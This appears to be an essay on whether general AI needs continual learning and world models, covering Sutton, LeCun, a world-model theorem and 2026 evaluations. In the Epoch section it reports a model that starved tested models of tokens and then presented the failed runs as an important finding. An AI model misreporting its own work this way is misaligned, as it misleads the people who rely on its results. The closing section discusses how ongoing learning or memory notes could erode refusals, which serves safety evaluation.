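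Suppose an agent can store only one number and has to predict a value that alternates between 0 and 1, switching every 100 steps. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step. If the agent instead moves its number halfway towards each value it sees, the squared error after a switch is 1, then 0.25, then 0.06, and averages about 0.013 over the 100 steps. An agent that had room for two numbers and could tell the two situations apart could stop learning and make no errors. The hypothesis is that the real world always has more situations than an agent has room for. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) restates the hypothesis so that it holds for an agent of any size, by treating the agent as part of the world it has to predict.

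The example also shows a gap in the argument, because a system can adapt without changing its weights. A program with fixed weights could repeat the last value in its input, and its average error would be only 0.01. Javed agrees that some adaptation can happen in the input, but gives an example of a deeper kind. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, and over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. It is hard to see how a robot could do the equivalent by keeping notes.

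Sutton and Javed blame the learning algorithm. They want each weight to have its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change when the model trains on a new example. They also want a regular supply of fresh units, which continual backpropagation provides. Javed thinks this could work for large language models, but only if developers trained them that way from the start. So they are proposing a new training method more than a replacement for the transformer. Their company, Oak Lab, has not yet shown that the method works at the scale of large language models.

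MuZero and V-JEPA 2 both learn a model of the world and then plan with it, so Sutton's further claim that nobody in the field has yet done this is too strong. Javed's version, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

Sutton had objected that language models learn what people would say rather than what will happen. In October 2025, Patel replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that imitating people gives a model a starting point, and that it can then learn from real results, as models had done in mathematics and programming. On this view, it hardly matters whether the starting point counts as a world model.

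### LeCun's case for sensory data

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, holds that text is the wrong main source of knowledge. In talks since 2024, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The 17 trillion tokens used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model total about 70 terabytes at four bytes each. A small child has taken in at least that much data through the eyes alone, and has learned things that writers rarely explain, such as how far a cup can tilt before it spills.

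A byte of video usually gives a learner much less information than a byte of text, because each moment looks nearly the same as the last. LeCun replies that this repetition is useful because it gives a network regularities to discover. People blind from birth pose a harder problem for the argument, because they receive none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence, although they have touch, hearing and a body to act with. Their example suggests that the volume of visual data matters less than the calculation implies, but it doesn't show how much general intelligence depends on acting in the world.

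LeCun claims that language models lack an adequate world model, that human-level AI needs one, and that developers should build it by predicting representations instead of tokens. The third claim is the most doubtful if it means avoiding transformers, because V-JEPA 2 uses them too.

### Why a capable agent must contain a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of long-term goals must contain a model of its environment. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how that environment behaves. The result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent could act intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

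Suppose a robot's push tips over a mug with an unknown probability p. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways over the next 100 pushes: by tipping the mug at most k times, or more than k times. It has to commit to one with its first move, for example by turning left for "at most k" and right for "more than k". If p is 0.3, a good robot turns right when k is 10 and left when k is 50. We raise k until its choice changes, which happens near 30, and conclude that p is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the environment.

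The error in the recovered probability p̂ is limited by

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

n is the number of steps, or sub-goals, in the longest goals the agent can handle. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.02 when n is 1,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain a more accurate model, although the model may still be badly wrong about rare events.

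The proof makes several assumptions:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities never change;
- the agent does not choose at random.

A mug that can break violates the second of these, and a robot with a worn motor violates the third. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, if δ is below one half.

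The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect without revealing anything about these probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's conditions because they failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

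This proof is the best support for the claim that general AI needs a world model, but it also counts against the claim that the model must be a separate part. It makes no assumption about architecture or training, so the model can be spread throughout a transformer's weights. Zhu likewise notes that a system trained only to choose actions can be seen as containing a model of the world. Richens and colleagues still see a case for building the model explicitly, because if an agent has to learn one anyway, its designers may as well make that easier.

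The theorem does not show that any existing language model meets its conditions, or that an agent uses its model to plan. It also does not require cameras. An agent that works only in spreadsheets would need a model of spreadsheets, while a robot would need a model of physical objects such as mugs. The theorem gives some support to the view that general AI needs continual learning. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent will have to do some of its learning as it goes where nobody can learn an adequate model in advance.

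### How the arguments fared in 2026

The clearest evidence against the broadest claims that general AI needs these ingredients comes from mathematics and theoretical physics. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to Latent Space. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI". A system evidently doesn't need a body, or weights that change while it works, to make discoveries. But Sutton points out that mathematics is a special case, because its rules are known exactly and a computer can check each step; a new employee has no such list of rules.

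Epoch AI tested something closer to Patel's argument by giving models the work of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch could not hand over the work at that level, because people would have had to check and correct every result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard.

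Some of the failures fit Patel's diagnosis. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Others look more like poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented this as an important finding about those models. A person might make that mistake on the first day and never again, but the scores are for finished work, so they don't show whether a model would improve over several months on the job. The newest models do improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, which weakens the claim that they cannot learn from experience at all. Epoch has also begun to automate one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

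People who train models still find repeated updates difficult. In a discussion that Patel hosted in September 2026, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates by supervised fine-tuning or distillation, according to 张's account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Reinforcement learning does less damage but adds little new knowledge. O'Neill and the other two guests, John Schulman and Beren Millidge, expected companies to go from releasing new models every three months to every week, every day and eventually every hour. If they are right, continual learning could arrive gradually rather than through a single breakthrough.

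Robotics gives LeCun's side more support. GR00T 2 succeeds at new tasks because of video and robot data that no text could have replaced. Patel observes that people can learn to operate today's robots remotely with very little practice, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work and robots mainly lack a better learner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 episode of Patel's podcast, the economist Ege Erdil predicted that AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. His median date for full automation was 2040.

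### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

If a model keeps learning after release, its pre-release safety test results may no longer hold, since interference could weaken its refusals of dangerous requests along with its other skills. Developers can manage to test every new version of one shared model, as Cursor does with Composer. But if 100 million users each had a copy that learned every day, developers would have 100 million new models to test each day.

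Keeping the weights fixed does not remove the problem, because a misleading note in memory can also change how a model behaves. Tests would have to cover the whole system, including its stored memory, and continue after release. The method of Richens and colleagues might eventually help, since it examines only an agent's choices and would not need retraining after each update, unlike a probe, which might. But so far they have tried it only in their 20-state environment.
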